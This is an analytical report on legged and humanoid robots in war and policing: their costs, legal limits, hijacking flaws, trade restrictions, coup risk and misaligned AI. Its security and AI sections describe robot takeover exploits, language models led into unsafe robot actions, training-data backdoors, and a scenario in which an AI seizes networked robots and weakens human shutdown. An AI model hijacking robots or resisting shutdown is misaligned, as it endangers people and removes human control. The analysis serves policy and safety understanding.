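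A parked UGV uses almost no power, but a humanoid has to keep correcting its balance even when it stands still. Reuters found that humanoids remain energy-intensive and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Falls are a particular danger for the Phantom MK-1 because it can't get up by itself. Open Magazine, drawing on a BBC report, says its hands are too weak to fire a weapon. The magazine also says the robot has no battery, but accounts of the Ukrainian trial describe a short battery life, so the sources may be describing different versions.

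Robert Griffin warns that humanoids can't handle open-ended uncertainty. His criticism is more credible because his own institute, in Florida, built the US Army's winning humanoid.

Evacuating the wounded is one of the most valuable jobs for UGVs, but the legged robots in the table cannot do it. A Phantom carries 20 kg and a Unitree B2 carries 40 kg, far less than a wounded adult weighs.

Complex robots would also worsen Ukraine's shortage of trained people. Korshak estimates that the battalion he visited had 200 to 250 people and ran dozens of UGVs. Its commander had more robots than people to operate them. A humanoid has more joints to maintain, so it would need more mechanics, and it would need at least as many operators unless it became much more autonomous.

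### Illustration: the cost of a delivery

A simple model shows how price and survival work together. Suppose a robot costs *P* and survives each trip with probability *s*, and only survived trips count as deliveries. The chance of at least one delivery is *s*, of at least two *s*², and so on. Adding these gives the expected number of deliveries before the robot is lost:

*s* + *s*² + *s*³ + … = *s* / (1 − *s*)

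The robot's cost per delivery is its price divided by that number:

*P*(1 − *s*) / *s*

The table assumes *s* = 0.88 for every machine, which gives 7.3 deliveries per robot, close to the lifespan Robot Today gives for a UGV. The prices and loads are rounded from the figures above where possible. The loads for the Go2 and the aerial drone are guesses, and the humanoid in the third row has the price and load that Foundation is aiming for.

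| Machine | Assumed price | Assumed load | Cost per delivery | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply UGV | $17,000 | 200 kg | $2,300 | $12 |
| Phantom MK-1 | $150,000 | 20 kg | $20,500 | $1,020 |
| Humanoid at Foundation's targets | $20,000 | 40 kg | $2,700 | $68 |
| Large quadruped | $100,000 | 40 kg | $13,600 | $340 |
| Unitree Go2 | $1,600 | 5 kg | $220 | $44 |
| Small aerial drone | $2,000 | 2 kg | $270 | $136 |

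To match a UGV that costs *C* per delivery, a robot needs a survival rate of at least *P* / (*P* + *C*). For the Phantom MK-1 that is:

150,000 / (150,000 + 2,300) ≈ 98.5%

To match the UGV per delivery, a humanoid would have to make about 65 deliveries before it was lost. To match it per kilogram, the humanoid would have to survive 99.85% of trips and make about 650 deliveries. At Foundation's target price and load, it would have to survive 90% of trips to match the UGV per delivery and 98% to match it per kilogram. A cheap humanoid could therefore compete at carrying one small, urgent item, such as a radio battery, but not at bulk supply.

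The Go2 looks surprisingly good because it is so cheap. Its problem is range, as the walk in Washington showed.

The result changes where wheels struggle. If a UGV survives only one trip in five, its cost per delivery rises to $68,000, and a Phantom could match that by surviving 69% of trips. Where no wheeled or tracked vehicle can get through, any legged robot that can is cheaper. A buyer's decision therefore depends largely on how often soldiers need deliveries to such places, and Ukraine's mission counts suggest that UGVs can do a great deal without reaching them.

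The model leaves out operators, repairs and the value of the cargo. It also understates the risk to slow machines. If the danger per hour is constant, a quadruped walking at 3.6 km/h is exposed 2.8 times as long as a UGV at 10 km/h, and its chance of surviving the same route drops from 88% to about 70%.

The model also leaves out the monetary value of the soldiers whom robots replace. Ukraine lost six UGVs trying to rescue one trapped man before a seventh brought him back after a 64 km mission. At $17,000 each, the six cost about $102,000, which is less than one Phantom.

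### Five to ten years?

Several forecasts put useful humanoid soldiers five to ten years away. A Chinese robot developer gives that range in CBS News' *Humanoid robot soldiers likely only 5-10 years away*. Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told Reuters that humanoids aren't practical on the battlefield now but "could very well be" in five to ten years. The Chinese military researchers who modelled an assault on a building also expected their equipment to be available within that time.

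This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer has a product to promote, Davis was speaking of a possibility, and the military researchers weren't writing only about humanoids. RAND gives no date and expects ground robots mainly to support infantry for the foreseeable future. Fedorov's deadline of March 2027 is at the other extreme. Ukraine's defence technology agency Brave1 has since opened a grant competition for combat humanoids, but it lets developers start with simple platforms and doesn't commit the army to using them.

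Wang Yonghua, the PLA researcher, said the timing would depend on technical breakthroughs, lower costs and mass production, and gave no year. Prices are falling and output is rising fast, but most of the robots sold so far are for indoor civilian use, and a version that survives rain and shrapnel will cost more.

Ukraine's experience suggests that Wang's list is too short. An officer told LB.ua that the UGVs supplied in 2025 came without Starlink terminals and were "rubbish" until soldiers added their own. Cheap, mass-produced robots were of little use without communications links, spare parts, workshops and trained operators, all of which humanoids will also need.

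Five to ten years could be too long an estimate if AI keeps improving at its current pace. On one test with a real two-armed robot, the top score by a language model doubled in two months. Armies at war also adopt useful machines quickly. The unit Korshak visited went from testing UGVs to using them for all its tactical supply in about six months.

Progress could also be slower than forecast, because hardware improves more slowly than software. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a robot battery that weighed about 12 kg in 2010 now weighs about 6 kg. If that rate continues, a battery of the same weight will store only about 26% more energy in five years and 59% more in ten. Drones and UGVs will also improve over that period, so humanoids will have to improve faster to catch up.

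Remotely controlled humanoids could well be inspecting ships and contaminated buildings within five years, since those jobs allow slow movement and a charger nearby. Humanoids might be able to assault a defended building within ten years, but they would have to work without a communications link, get up after a fall and be cheap enough to lose. The software may well be ready before the batteries and joints.

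## What could go wrong with armed or hijacked robots?

A legged robot could do serious harm long before it could fight well enough to replace a soldier. It might shoot someone trying to surrender, or a stranger might hijack it and look through its cameras. Drones and wheeled robots already pose most of these dangers. Legs and hands add to the danger mainly when a robot works indoors and close to people, or takes over a job that used to need a person's cooperation.

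### Civilians, the wounded and surrender

The laws of war forbid attacks on fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and on civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains why these rules are hard to follow with an autonomous weapon. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a stored profile, such as a shape or a heat pattern. The user therefore has to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, everywhere it operates and for as long as it is active.

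That is feasible for an enemy warship, which is still a military target an hour later, but a person can change from a lawful target to a protected one within seconds. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look, to a sensor, much like one who is about to shoulder the rifle and fire. There is also no agreed signal for surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to talk. A civilian's legal protection can depend on motive, which a camera can't record. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps legal protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft.

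Even a very accurate robot would make many mistakes in a building full of civilians. Suppose 95 civilians and five fighters are inside, and a robot classifies each person correctly 99% of the time. On average it labels 4.95 fighters and 0.95 civilians as fighters, so the share of its "fighters" who are really civilians is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 4.95) ≈ 16%

About one in six of the people the robot marked for attack would be a civilian. The numbers are invented, but the same problem would arise in most towns, because civilians usually outnumber fighters.

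An army that sent in many robots unable to recognise surrender might also break the rule against "denial of quarter", or fighting so that nobody survives. Armies have mostly avoided these problems so far by using autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually with a person supervising and no civilians nearby. Robots clearing an apartment block would be fighting people, probably with civilians nearby.

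Supporters of military robots reply that a robot can risk waiting before it shoots. A soldier who hesitates in a doorway may die, and fear leads people to shoot too early. A robot could let the other side fire first. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at UCLA, told Baptista that a robot can become "expendable" if losing it saves a human life.

Police work offers some support for this. Matthew Malchano, a vice president of Boston Dynamics, told a congressional hearing in March 2026 that one of the company's robots had "taken bullets in the line of duty". His testimony, published with Fenkell's *Statement by Max Fenkell* (2026), cites a 2024 Massachusetts news report that credited the robot dog with avoiding possible bloodshed. Boston Dynamics sells these robots, so Malchano had a reason to pick a flattering case, but the advantage is real when a person watches through the robot's cameras and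 decides what to do.

Waiting gives a robot more time but doesn't help it interpret a gesture. An autonomous robot that holds its fire for ten seconds still has to decide whether the man on the floor is wounded or reaching for a gun. Commanders may not want it to wait, particularly if soldiers are following it up the stairs. Its orders and software would have to make it wait, and the Chinese researchers who modelled robots clearing a building left out both the rules of engagement and the treatment of civilians.

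The ICRC's objections apply to any autonomous weapon, but legs make the problem worse by letting the weapon enter stairwells and bedrooms, where civilians shelter and the wounded hide. Radio links are also weak there, so an army has more reason to let the robot operate autonomously. However, unlike an explosive drone, which destroys itself when it attacks, a legged robot could stay in the room and guard a prisoner until soldiers arrived.

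### Would robots make wars easier to start?

Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die. If robots take the soldiers' place, a war costs fewer lives at home and a government may choose force more readily. A simple example shows how this could work. Suppose a leader values victory at 100 units, expects to spend 40 in money and equipment, and counts the political cost of dead soldiers as 80. The total cost is 120, so the leader stays out. If robots cut the deaths by 30%, the cost becomes:

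40 + 0.7 × 80 = 96

The war now looks worthwhile, but it would not if the robots themselves added more than four units of cost. Lower losses from casualties therefore change decisions mainly when a leader was already close to attacking. The calculation leaves out deaths on the other side, which robots might increase.

Drones are the closest real evidence, since they removed pilots from danger two decades before anyone sent a humanoid to a war. The United States has used them for years against militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how often the United States would have sent crewed aircraft instead. Survey experiments can isolate the effect better. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke used them to test Americans' attitudes and found that drones had important but nuanced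 effects on support for military action.

Other research suggests that unmanned machines can also keep a crisis from growing. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through simulated crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The participants responded with more restraint when the aircraft was a drone. President Trump likewise called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

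These results suggest that a government may send machines into danger more often, but have less reason to retaliate when they are destroyed. Robots could also prevent some wars by making invasion harder. Ukraine turned to ground robots after Russia had invaded, to save soldiers it could not easily replace. A neighbour that saw such a defence in advance might hesitate to attack.

A country can already bomb from the air with little risk to its own people, but it still needs infantry to take and hold a town. Legged robots that could do an infantry soldier's work would remove a much larger political obstacle to war than drones did. Today's humanoids are nowhere near capable of that work, so for now the argument applies far more to drones and UGVs than to legged robots.

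### Hijacking and spying

Whoever takes over a robot can use its cameras, microphones and motors. Security researchers have shown several ways to do this since 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes what the magazine believes was the first major public attack on a commercial humanoid. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) examines the data that Unitree's G1 humanoid sends out. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports later work by independent researcher Olivier Laflamme on a version of the G1 for developers and universities.

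American-made robots have similar problems. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published two advisories about Ghost's robot dog, both titled *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (INCIBE, 2025; INCIBE, 2026). *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) is one source for the status of the fixes.

| Published | Robots | Finding | Fixed? | Source |
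|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | A nearby attacker could take full control | Unitree said it had completed most fixes | IEEE Spectrum |
| September 2025 | Unitree G1 | The robot sent sensor and status data to outside servers without telling its operator | Unitree disputed the concern and promised clearer permissions | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Ghost Vision 60 | An attacker could impersonate the operator and take full control | No fix reported | INCIBE |
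| July 2026 | Ghost Vision 60 control app | An attacker on the robot's network could watch, steer and lock out the operator | No fix reported | INCIBE |
| August 2026 | Unitree G1 EDU | A nearby attacker could take full control | One part in July; September firmware reportedly blocks the rest | The Hacker News, Modern Robotics & A.I. |

The first of these findings was especially serious because a hijacked robot could automatically find and take over other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range. The four affected models included most of Unitree's best-known products. An outbreak would spread more slowly than one on the internet because the robots have to be near each other. Laflamme's attack could spread the same way, but he tested it on only two robots in one room.

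Unitree has become easier for security researchers to work with. In 2025, the researchers contacted the company in May, got no answers after July and then published their findings. In 2026, Unitree fixed a missing ownership check in its cloud service within about two months of Laflamme's report and paid him. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Laflamme considered the cooperation close to ideal. But he has not checked whether the September firmware works, and nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models share the flaws.

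The spying claim is harder to settle. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 sent data every 300 seconds. According to Pandaily, Unitree says its robots work offline by default and, once connected, send only basic information such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. Both sides may be partly right, because "sensor data" can mean a motor's temperature as well as a video. IEEE Spectrum reports that the stream could include sound and pictures, which is weaker evidence than intercepting them as they leave the robot. The finding shows that the G1 sent data without notice, but doesn't prove that anyone in China used it to spy.

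A companion study by the same research effort, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), also describes careful security work by Unitree, including two layers of encryption. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. This is not reassuring, because it implies that other robots are less secure. Unitree's robots also attract more attention because researchers can afford them. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, cites an official record of a back door in the company's older Go1.

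A takeover could also injure someone. Laflamme says the G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and warns that an attacker could switch off its collision detection. *Not an Accident* (2026) argues that humanoids give attackers further opportunities because they change shape as they move and rely on posture for stability. Researchers have also induced language models that control robots to take unsafe actions. Antipov (2026) describes one such demonstration, with a Unitree Go2 at the Black Hat security conference, in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*.

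The Ghost findings matter more for war, because the Vision 60's main customers are armed forces and governments. A US import ban cites the risk of hacking, but buying an American robot doesn't remove that risk. The July attacks require access to the robot's own network, and INCIBE records no known use of the flaws by real attackers. Military customers may also run different software or stronger encryption. But an enemy would have far more time and money than the Spanish researchers. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because opponents try to hack and deceive them.

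Owners can reduce the danger by connecting their robots only to an isolated network and turning off Bluetooth, as Mayoral-Vilches recommends. An army can do this more easily than a household, but it still needs a radio link for soldiers to steer the robot. Many known flaws also remain unfixed. The Robotic Hacking Community, a volunteer group, found confirmed fixes for only 127 of the 255 robot flaws in its new database, about half, compared with 90% for AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it.

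Training data is another possible route for an attack. At the March hearing, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that sells such data, warned that American robots trained on Chinese data could pick up hidden faults or back doors. His company would gain from limits on Chinese data, and he gave no example of such an attack on a robot. But an attack of this kind would be hard to detect, because the robot could behave normally until it met a particular trigger.

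Most of these weaknesses come from wireless links and cloud accounts, so they are not specific to robots with legs. In 2026 a researcher used a digital certificate they had extracted from one Shark robot vacuum cleaner to control another, including the live camera on some models. The maker later fixed the problem. A hijacked vacuum cleaner with a camera can be used to spy on a living room. A hijacked humanoid with working hands could also open a door or carry something away, and a hijacked robot with a gun could kill.

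### Police and border robots

Robots can make repression easier because they don't tire, quit or sympathise with a crowd. Governments can also use them more easily at home than on a battlefield, because floors are flat, chargers are close and routes aren't being shelled. A humanoid that would be useless in a trench could stand at a checkpoint for most of a day if it had spare batteries.

Police use robot dogs for ordinary work. Malchano said that police departments use Boston Dynamics' robots and that the US Secret Service uses them to protect the president. Britain's Nottinghamshire police began testing a Unitree Go2, one of the models with the 2025 flaw. Andreas Makris, who helped find the flaw, says he tried to warn the force before publishing and got no reply. An attacker who hijacked a police robot would be able to watch police operations, and people might trust the robot because it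 was in police colours.

The evidence for humanoids is weaker. A photograph caption in NextGenDefense describes UBTech humanoids as "set to be deployed" along China's border with Vietnam, without saying what they would do there. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, describes humanoids for riot control at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. AI wrote that summary, and part of the entry discusses a shop robot and battery labels instead. Both items, like Foundation's talks about patrolling the Mexican border, show stated interest at most.

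Arming such robots would be a much larger step than using them as cameras or guides. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for treaty talks, the ICRC warns that autonomous weapons built to attack people could spread from armies to police forces. Human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort and no more than they need, but a weapon that fires at anyone who matches a profile can't try talking first. The ICRC also expects that armed groups and criminals could get such weapons and modify them, though a small drone would usually suit them better than a robot dog.

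Police robots can also protect the public. An officer who watches from a safe place has less reason to shoot in panic, and the robot's cameras record what happened. Whether this makes policing gentler depends on who controls the recordings and whether a court sees them, because a government that wants to frighten protesters can keep them secret.

A drone is better than a walking robot for following a crowd through the streets. A walking robot is more useful once people have gone home, because it can climb the stairs to someone's flat and, if it has good hands, could eventually help to arrest them.

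### Could robots replace obedient soldiers?

Anyone who wants to seize power by force needs many others to cooperate, and sometimes they refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, Xu Qinxian, commander of the PLA's 38th Group Army, refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing, but the leadership found other officers who would.

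Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A small group would not need the consent of soldiers and officials if machines did their work. The group might be able to order AI systems to be loyal to one leader, hide a loyalty inside systems that appear to serve everyone, or keep the most capable AI for itself. Judging from history, as few as 10,000 obedient military drones might be enough to take power, according to notes for Davidson's podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

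Small forces have carried out successful coups, but often because the rest of the army stood aside or joined them. A plotter with 10,000 robots would have to defeat or bluff any troops who did neither. The robots would also need many people to run them at present. The Ukrainian robot battalion described earlier had 200 to 250 people for its dozens of UGVs. If it had 50 robots, that is four or five people per robot, and at that ratio a force of 10,000 would need 40,000 to 50,000 people. Guard duty in a capital would take fewer people than supply runs under fire, but the plotter would still depend on technicians who could refuse to charge the batteries.

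Davidson's argument concerns much more capable AI than today's, so current staffing doesn't refute it. The danger it describes grows with autonomy and easy maintenance rather than with the number of robots. Outside observers should therefore watch how many people a robot unit needs and who can send orders or software updates to all of its machines at once. Ten thousand robots controlled from one account are easier to misuse than the same number split among a hundred commanders. The Unitree flaws make this a practical concern, because someone who stole such an account could misuse the robots without holding any office.

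Safeguards against coups can also be abused. A leader could use a claimed fear of a coup to justify putting allies in charge of AI companies or building a loyal robot force before a rival does. Safeguards that require several institutions to agree are harder to abuse this way.

Legs and hands matter more for seizing power than for most of the other risks. Drones can threaten a parliament, but a group that wants to govern has to occupy offices, guard corridors and detain people, usually without destroying the building. Wheeled robots can do some of this in buildings with level floors and lifts. A capable humanoid could do nearly all of it, though no existing model comes close.

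### AI systems with access to robots

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might do serious damage through computers alone, but networked robots would also let it act in the physical world. It wouldn't have to build them if it could take over robots people had already bought.

Several parts of this scenario have happened in tests, though in separate tests and with people setting the goals.

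| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI controls a robot's body | Demonstrated, with many failures | Language models have controlled a simulated G1 and a real two-armed robot |
| AI finds unknown software flaws | Demonstrated | Anthropic's Claude has found new flaws in widely used software, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reports |
| AI running on a robot prepares an attack on other systems | Demonstrated | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, with a G1 |
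| One hijacked robot takes over another | Demonstrated on two robots | Laflamme's test, in The Hacker News |
| AI takes over many robots for its own purposes | Conjecture | None of these tests |
| Robots charge, repair and supply themselves without people | Conjecture | None of these tests |

In the third step, the researchers put an AI security agent on the G1, and it moved from gathering information to preparing an attack on targets such as the manufacturer's cloud service. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers chose to run the agent on the robot, and any small computer with the same connection could have done the same. The test shows that a robot can be used as a base for hacking, but it doesn't show that robots are especially well suited to it.

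For now, a misaligned AI would gain little from the world's humanoids. Most went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres, and many can't do useful work with their hands. An AI could instead pay or deceive a person to move or build things, and the person would do it better. Cars, drones and industrial machines would also give it more force than a humanoid such as the G1.

This reply weakens as robots improve and become more common. AI systems now depend on people to run the power stations, chip factories and data centres that keep them working, so people could in principle stop a dangerous system by refusing to do that work. Robots could erode that protection by doing those jobs themselves, for which skilled hands matter more than legs.

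Protection against a coup can conflict with protection against misaligned AI. A robot army that obeys every order is useful to a plotter, so by Davidson's argument, robots should refuse unlawful commands. But a robot that can refuse its commander may also refuse when its judgement is wrong, or when someone has tampered with it. Designers could ease the conflict by building robots that can refuse to attack but never resist being switched off. A plotter could then disable the robots but not use them to attack anyone, provided that nobody could secretly rewrite the rule.

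## Can restrictions on trade and purchases reduce the risk?

A government can restrict which robots enter the country, which robots its agencies buy, and which parts its companies sell to a rival. The United States has gone furthest in restricting imports. Its import ban of July 2026 may reduce spying and dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it can't reduce the PLA's access to robots, because the PLA can buy them from factories in China. Export controls on parts could limit that access, but China already makes most of the parts.

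### The American import ban

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Equipment on the list can't get FCC approval, which most electronic devices need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States.

A group of federal agencies convened by the White House, not the FCC, chose the products. According to the FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), the agencies had sent it a formal finding the day before, and the law then required it to act. The agencies warned that the country could lose access to robots it had come to rely on, and that hackers or foreign governments could take control of the robots or use them to watch Americans.

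The agencies cited real incidents as well as hypothetical ones. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three real ones. One was a flaw from early 2026 that exposed the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots, reportedly up to 7,000. The others were a back door in a foreign-made robot dog and the Unitree flaw that could spread from robot to robot.

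Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) sets out the definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that meets all four of these conditions:

1. It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
2. It works at a distance from a human operator, following commands, sensor data or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
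4. It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote operation.

The definition covers humanoids and robot dogs, whether autonomous or teleoperated. It also covers many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. In August the FCC added that warehouse vehicles may qualify even if they only follow fixed routes. The definition excludes drones, connected cars, rail vehicles, underwater vehicles, medical devices and stationary robot arms.

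The list doesn't cover parts, so an American company can still import a Chinese actuator or battery. One exception is a separate FCC rule adopted six days earlier, which K&L Gates says bars approval of new devices containing certain electronic components from companies named on the Covered List. Those companies include Huawei but not Unitree.

### Which robots count as foreign?

The maker's nationality doesn't matter. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a robot escapes the ban if it meets the "domestic end product" standard in federal purchasing rules. The company must manufacture it in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% for products delivered from 2029. (K&L Gates gives 70%, but Sidley and two other law firms give 75%.)

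If a robot's components cost $10,000, American parts must account for more than $6,500 of that now, and more than $7,500 from 2029. The table applies this test to hypothetical robots.

| Robot | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Designed in California, built in Japan | Yes |
| Designed in China, built in Ohio with 80% American parts | No |
| Designed in California, built in Ohio with 70% American parts | Not until 2029 |
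| Designed in California, built in Ohio with half American and half South Korean parts | Yes, unless a waiver for off-the-shelf products applies |

The waiver in the last row could determine whether companies planning factories have to find American parts or only move final assembly to the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that the purchasing rules waive the 65% requirement for commercial off-the-shelf products. If the FCC applies that waiver to robots, a company could assemble a commercial robot in Ohio entirely from Chinese parts and still sell it. K&L Gates, citing the FCC's own guidance, describes the 65% share as a requirement and doesn't mention a waiver, so it isn't clear whether the waiver applies to robots.

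The test also covers robots made in allied countries. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* notes that the ban applies to an American company that builds its robots in Canada, Britain, Japan or South Korea. Many of these companies may get exemptions, since Reuters' sources expected the government to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

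### Existing models and exemptions

The ban applies only to new models. Owners can keep their robots, and shops can continue to import and sell models that the FCC has already approved, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Ma reports that all of Unitree's main products are already approved, including the G1, H2 and R1 humanoids and the Go2, B2 and A2 robot dogs.

Some of the robots behind the government's security concerns are therefore still on sale, including the Go2, B2 and G1, which had the self-spreading flaw that Unitree says it has mostly fixed. The company couldn't sell a more secure successor in the United States without an exemption.

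The ban could have made existing robots less safe, because FCC rules normally forbid changes to equipment on the Covered List, including security updates. The FCC waived this rule for software updates that reduce harm to consumers, at least until 1 January 2029. Hardware changes are still forbidden, so a maker can't replace an insecure radio chip in an approved model.

A company that wants to sell a new foreign-made model can apply to the Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense, for "Conditional Approval". It must disclose its owners, its suppliers and the origin of its components, and submit a plan and timeline for moving production to the United States. Sidley adds that the plan must specify how many people the company will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest. The company then reports its progress every quarter. Applications close on 1 January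 2028.

Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that relies significantly on Chinese suppliers, regardless of what it promises to build in America. The early approvals fit that prediction. *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company* (Davis, 2026) reports that the Swedish company Husqvarna received the first robot exemption in September, for four lawnmower platforms. By 30 October, 13 makers had exemptions, most of them in industrial and logistics robotics, and the large Chinese vacuum cleaner brands had none. This count comes from *US-Saugroboter-Bann* (Schock, 2026), an article on a German consumer site that relies on another site's report.

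### Does the ban reduce the risks?

An American-made robot with flaws like those in Ghost's Vision 60 could pass the FCC's test. A security standard for every robot, with independent testing and a deadline for fixing flaws, would address this problem more directly.

But testing has a limit too, because a maker can change a robot's software after the test. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), thinks the administration's main concern is the Chinese government's authority over companies in China. The best security argument for a ban is that a robot could pass every test and then receive a malicious update on Beijing's orders.

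The argument for the FCC's ban better supports a rule based on who controls a robot's maker. The US Commerce Department's rule on connected cars works that way, targeting links to China and Russia and giving carmakers several model years to comply. The FCC's ban took effect at once. It bars a Japanese robot that poses no danger from such links, but could miss a robot from a Chinese-controlled company with an American factory and American parts. The Department of War can exempt the Japanese robot, but it has no say over a robot that counts as domestic.

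The country of production does matter for supply risk. If a conflict cut off Chinese robots, an American warehouse that depended on them could lose its source of replacements. The ban reduces this risk only if other suppliers fill the gap. Until they do, American buyers have fewer robots to choose from.

The ban has almost no effect on Chinese military power. It might have weakened the PLA indirectly by reducing the income of the companies whose robots it can use, but the sums are small. The United States accounted for 13.3% of Unitree's revenue in the latest period in its prospectus, down from 19.5% in the one before. If that period was 2025, when humanoids and quadrupeds brought in RMB 1,566 million, the American share of those sales was about:

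0.133 × 1,566 million ≈ RMB 208 million, or $30 million

Unitree's revenue grew by 56% in the first nine months of 2026, so losing the whole American market would cancel only about a quarter of that growth. It also won't lose that market at once, since its current models remain on sale. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, concludes in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) that the ban "will not materially slow China's overall humanoid development".

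### Bills to limit federal purchases

The FCC's ban doesn't apply to the federal government's purchases. The Pentagon has separate limits on buying from Unitree because of the company's 1260H listing, but these don't apply to civilian agencies.

Members of Congress have proposed purchasing restrictions to close this gap, including Section 163 of the House defence bill for fiscal 2027, the American Security Robotics Act and the GUARD Act. Section 163 will take effect only if the House and Senate agree on a common text that includes it and that text becomes law. Negotiators often rewrite or drop such sections. Demaitre also mentions a November 2025 bill that would stop the federal government from buying AI-equipped humanoids from companies that supply the armed forces of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

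The effect of such a law depends on which companies and products it covers. A ban on companies that supply the PLA would require evidence that they do, and the public record contains no proven sale by Unitree to the PLA. A ban on every robot made in China would be easier to enforce, but would also exclude makers with no military links. A law that covers only complete robots would still let agencies buy American robots with Chinese motors and radios.

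A purchasing ban has some advantages over an import ban. It would protect the places where spying would do the most damage, such as military bases, laboratories and border posts, while leaving universities and shops free to buy cheap robots. It would also guarantee American makers some customers. It wouldn't necessarily stop a city's police from buying a Unitree robot dog with local money, though Congress could attach conditions to federal grants. The law should let the armed forces buy a few Chinese robots for testing, since soldiers may one day have to disable similar ones.

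### Export controls on parts

Import and purchasing bans affect what Americans use. To slow the PLA, the United States would have to keep China from getting something its robots need. Export controls on a part work best when few countries make it, China can't replace it soon, and sellers can tell military buyers from civilian ones. No robot part clearly meets all three conditions.

| Part | Who makes it | Can China replace it? | Can sellers separate military from civilian use? |
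|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia leads | Partly | Rarely |
| Actuators | China and many others | It already makes them | No |
| Precision screws | European, Japanese and, increasingly, Chinese firms | Probably, with time | No |
| Sensors | Many countries; China is strong in lidar | Mostly | Only for specialised types |
| Software | Mainly American and Chinese developers | Largely | Only if the seller runs it on its own servers |
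| Open research | Universities and companies worldwide | It can simply read it | No |

**AI chips** offer the most leverage. A robot developer needs powerful chips in a data centre to train models, and a smaller one inside the robot to run them. China still depends on foreign suppliers for some of these, and many Chinese robot makers have built their software around Nvidia's chips. American companies benefit from these ties too, and an analyst told Chan that the FCC's ban could disrupt their partnerships with Chinese companies, such as Nvidia's with Unitree.

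Chinese companies such as Huawei make AI chips too. A robot maker that switches to them needs time to adapt and retest its software, and a weaker chip may run the same model more slowly. Strict chip controls would therefore delay the most autonomous robots but have little effect on remote-controlled ones, which need far less computing power.

It would also be hard to keep chips from the PLA without keeping them from everyone in China, because a robot in a theme park and a robot in a military laboratory can use the same small computer. If each robot needs one, a few diverted orders could supply a thousand military robots, a number equal to less than 3% of the more than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. A total ban would be easier to enforce, but Nvidia would lose its Chinese robot customers, who would then have a strong reason to help Chinese chipmakers improve.

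**Actuators** are a poor target for export controls because Chinese makers such as Unitree already develop their own, and even Ghost used to buy its motors from China. American controls would mostly take business from the few Western firms that sell actuators to China.

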